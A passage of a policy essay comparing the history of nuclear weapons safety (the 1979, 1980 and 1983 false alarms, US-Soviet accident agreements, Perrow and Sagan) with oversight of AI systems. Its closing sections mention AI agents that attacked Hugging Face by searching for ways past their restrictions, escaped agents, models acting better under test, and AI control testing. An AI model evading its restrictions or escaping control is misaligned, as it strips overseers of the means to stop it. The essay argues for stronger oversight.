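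The US arsenal's nuclear safety record was perfect, as the physicist Kidder observed in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, but 32 accidents are too few to prove much. Even if each accident had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, the country would have had about one chance in 20 of getting through all of them without one. To show from experience alone that the chance is below one in a million per accident, it would have to get through about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. For the same reason, the fact that people contained every disclosed AI incident of 2026 is weak evidence that they will contain the next one.

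### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at the American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system.

On June 3, 1980, the displays again showed Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before officers decided the pattern made no sense. A faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar had caused the false alarm.

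The third alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few and reported a malfunction. The system had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date during the alarm.

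In all three cases a machine was wrong, and people who had a few minutes to think worked out why. This helps explain why nearly every practitioner in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey wants humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. But they could correct the machine only because they had something to compare its output with. In 1979 and 1980 they had separate sensors, while Petrov had little more than his sense of what an attack would look like. If an AI system filters all the sensor data before anyone sees it, an officer might have no independent source to check the system against.

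### Agreements with Moscow

Neither superpower could prevent accidental war alone, because the risk also depended on how the other side interpreted events. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive. The two governments set up a hotline the next year, at first a teletype link.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Other clauses covered unidentified objects on warning systems and advance notice of certain missile tests. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open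 nuclear risk reduction centers in both capitals, staffed around the clock to exchange notifications.

These agreements did not require either side to give up weapons or trust the other's intentions. The Soviet Union had good reason to want the United States to keep its bombs from going off by accident. The agreements did not prevent the false alarms, and nobody can show that they prevented a war. But they show that bitter rivals can cooperate on a shared hazard once both believe it is real.

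A similar agreement on AI could require each government to report an AI agent that had escaped its control and might look like an attack. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a channel to China for this purpose. Compliance would be harder to judge than with nuclear accidents. A nuclear explosion is almost impossible to hide, but a government could conceal an escaped agent or falsely blame one for its own cyberattack. Reporting an escape could also reveal how advanced a secret model was. A false report would be easier to expose if both sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence to share.

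### Two theories of the same record

Scholars disagree about whether organizations can run such dangerous technology safely for long. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents were surprisingly rare. According to high reliability theory, which grew out of this work, such organizations stay safe because leaders put safety first, people and machines have backups, training is constant, and operators have the authority to act on what they see.

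In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly linked that the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. He concluded that such systems are bound to have a serious accident eventually, and that backups can make things worse because they add complexity.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a demanding test for Perrow's theory, since the forces had money, discipline and an excellent record. Sagan found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm ring the wrong bell, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed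 fighters. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

Three days later, a satellite appeared over the horizon while operators at a radar post in New Jersey were running a test tape, and they reported a missile heading for Florida. The false alarm in Colorado, seventeen years later, also involved test data that looked real. Sagan concluded that organizations learn less from near misses than high reliability theory predicts, because they have goals besides safety and because people hide mistakes or blame the lowest-ranking person. The slow repairs to old bombs fit this view.

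High reliability theorists can reply that the safeguards worked. At Goldsboro the last switch prevented a nuclear detonation, and in 1979 officers checked the sensors and no one fired. La Porte also objected that the Berkeley group had described how certain organizations performed well and had never promised freedom from accidents. Good safeguards would produce a record of many close calls and no catastrophe, but so would moderate safeguards and some luck.

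Sagan's evidence about learning is stronger than his evidence about whether a catastrophe is inevitable. For AI, the disagreement matters most when a ministry decides how to respond to a minor incident. If the ministry treats the incident as proof that its safeguards work, as the officials who answered Fowler with more studies did, it will probably leave the fault unfixed.

### From warheads to AI models

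Under the 1968 limit for accidents, officials assume that a bomber has crashed and judge whether the weapon stays safe, so they don't have to agree on how often bombers crash. An agency could likewise assume that a model on its network has learned the wrong goal, then test how much damage it could do before somebody stopped it. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has developed this approach under the name "AI control". A skeptical official could pay for such a test without conceding that the danger is likely.

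The Drell panel's red teams and burden of proof would also apply to AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy currently leans the other way, with a board that meets monthly to remove requirements. Armed forces also face their own version of "always" and "never" with AI, because an enemy could try to trigger a battle-management agent's off switch. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem and still included a switch.

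But their methods assumed that the hazard had no aims. A fire doesn't look for a way around a strong link, and a warhead doesn't act on its own, copy itself or behave better during a test. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face searched for ways past their restrictions. An agent that has defeated one safeguard may also use what it learned against the next, so engineers can't treat the two safeguards as independent. Security planning normally separates threats from vulnerabilities, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that weak oversight of a powerful AI system, a vulnerability, could turn the system itself into a threat.

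The other large difference is that the American government owned the warheads and the laboratories, so Sandia's engineers could test components by burning them, read the accident reports and raise their objections with the officials responsible. Companies hold most of the comparable knowledge about AI, and the Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to build enough expertise to judge the companies' claims for themselves.

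Safety changes could spread faster in AI than they did in nuclear weapons, because users replace AI models every few months. Sandia got its safety design into the arsenal mostly by adding it to each new type of weapon, and a defense ministry could similarly write control requirements into each new AI contract. The pace of the nuclear repairs would be too slow for AI. Sixteen years passed between Fowler's letter and Cheney's permanent ban, even though the government had the weapons, the experts and the evidence.
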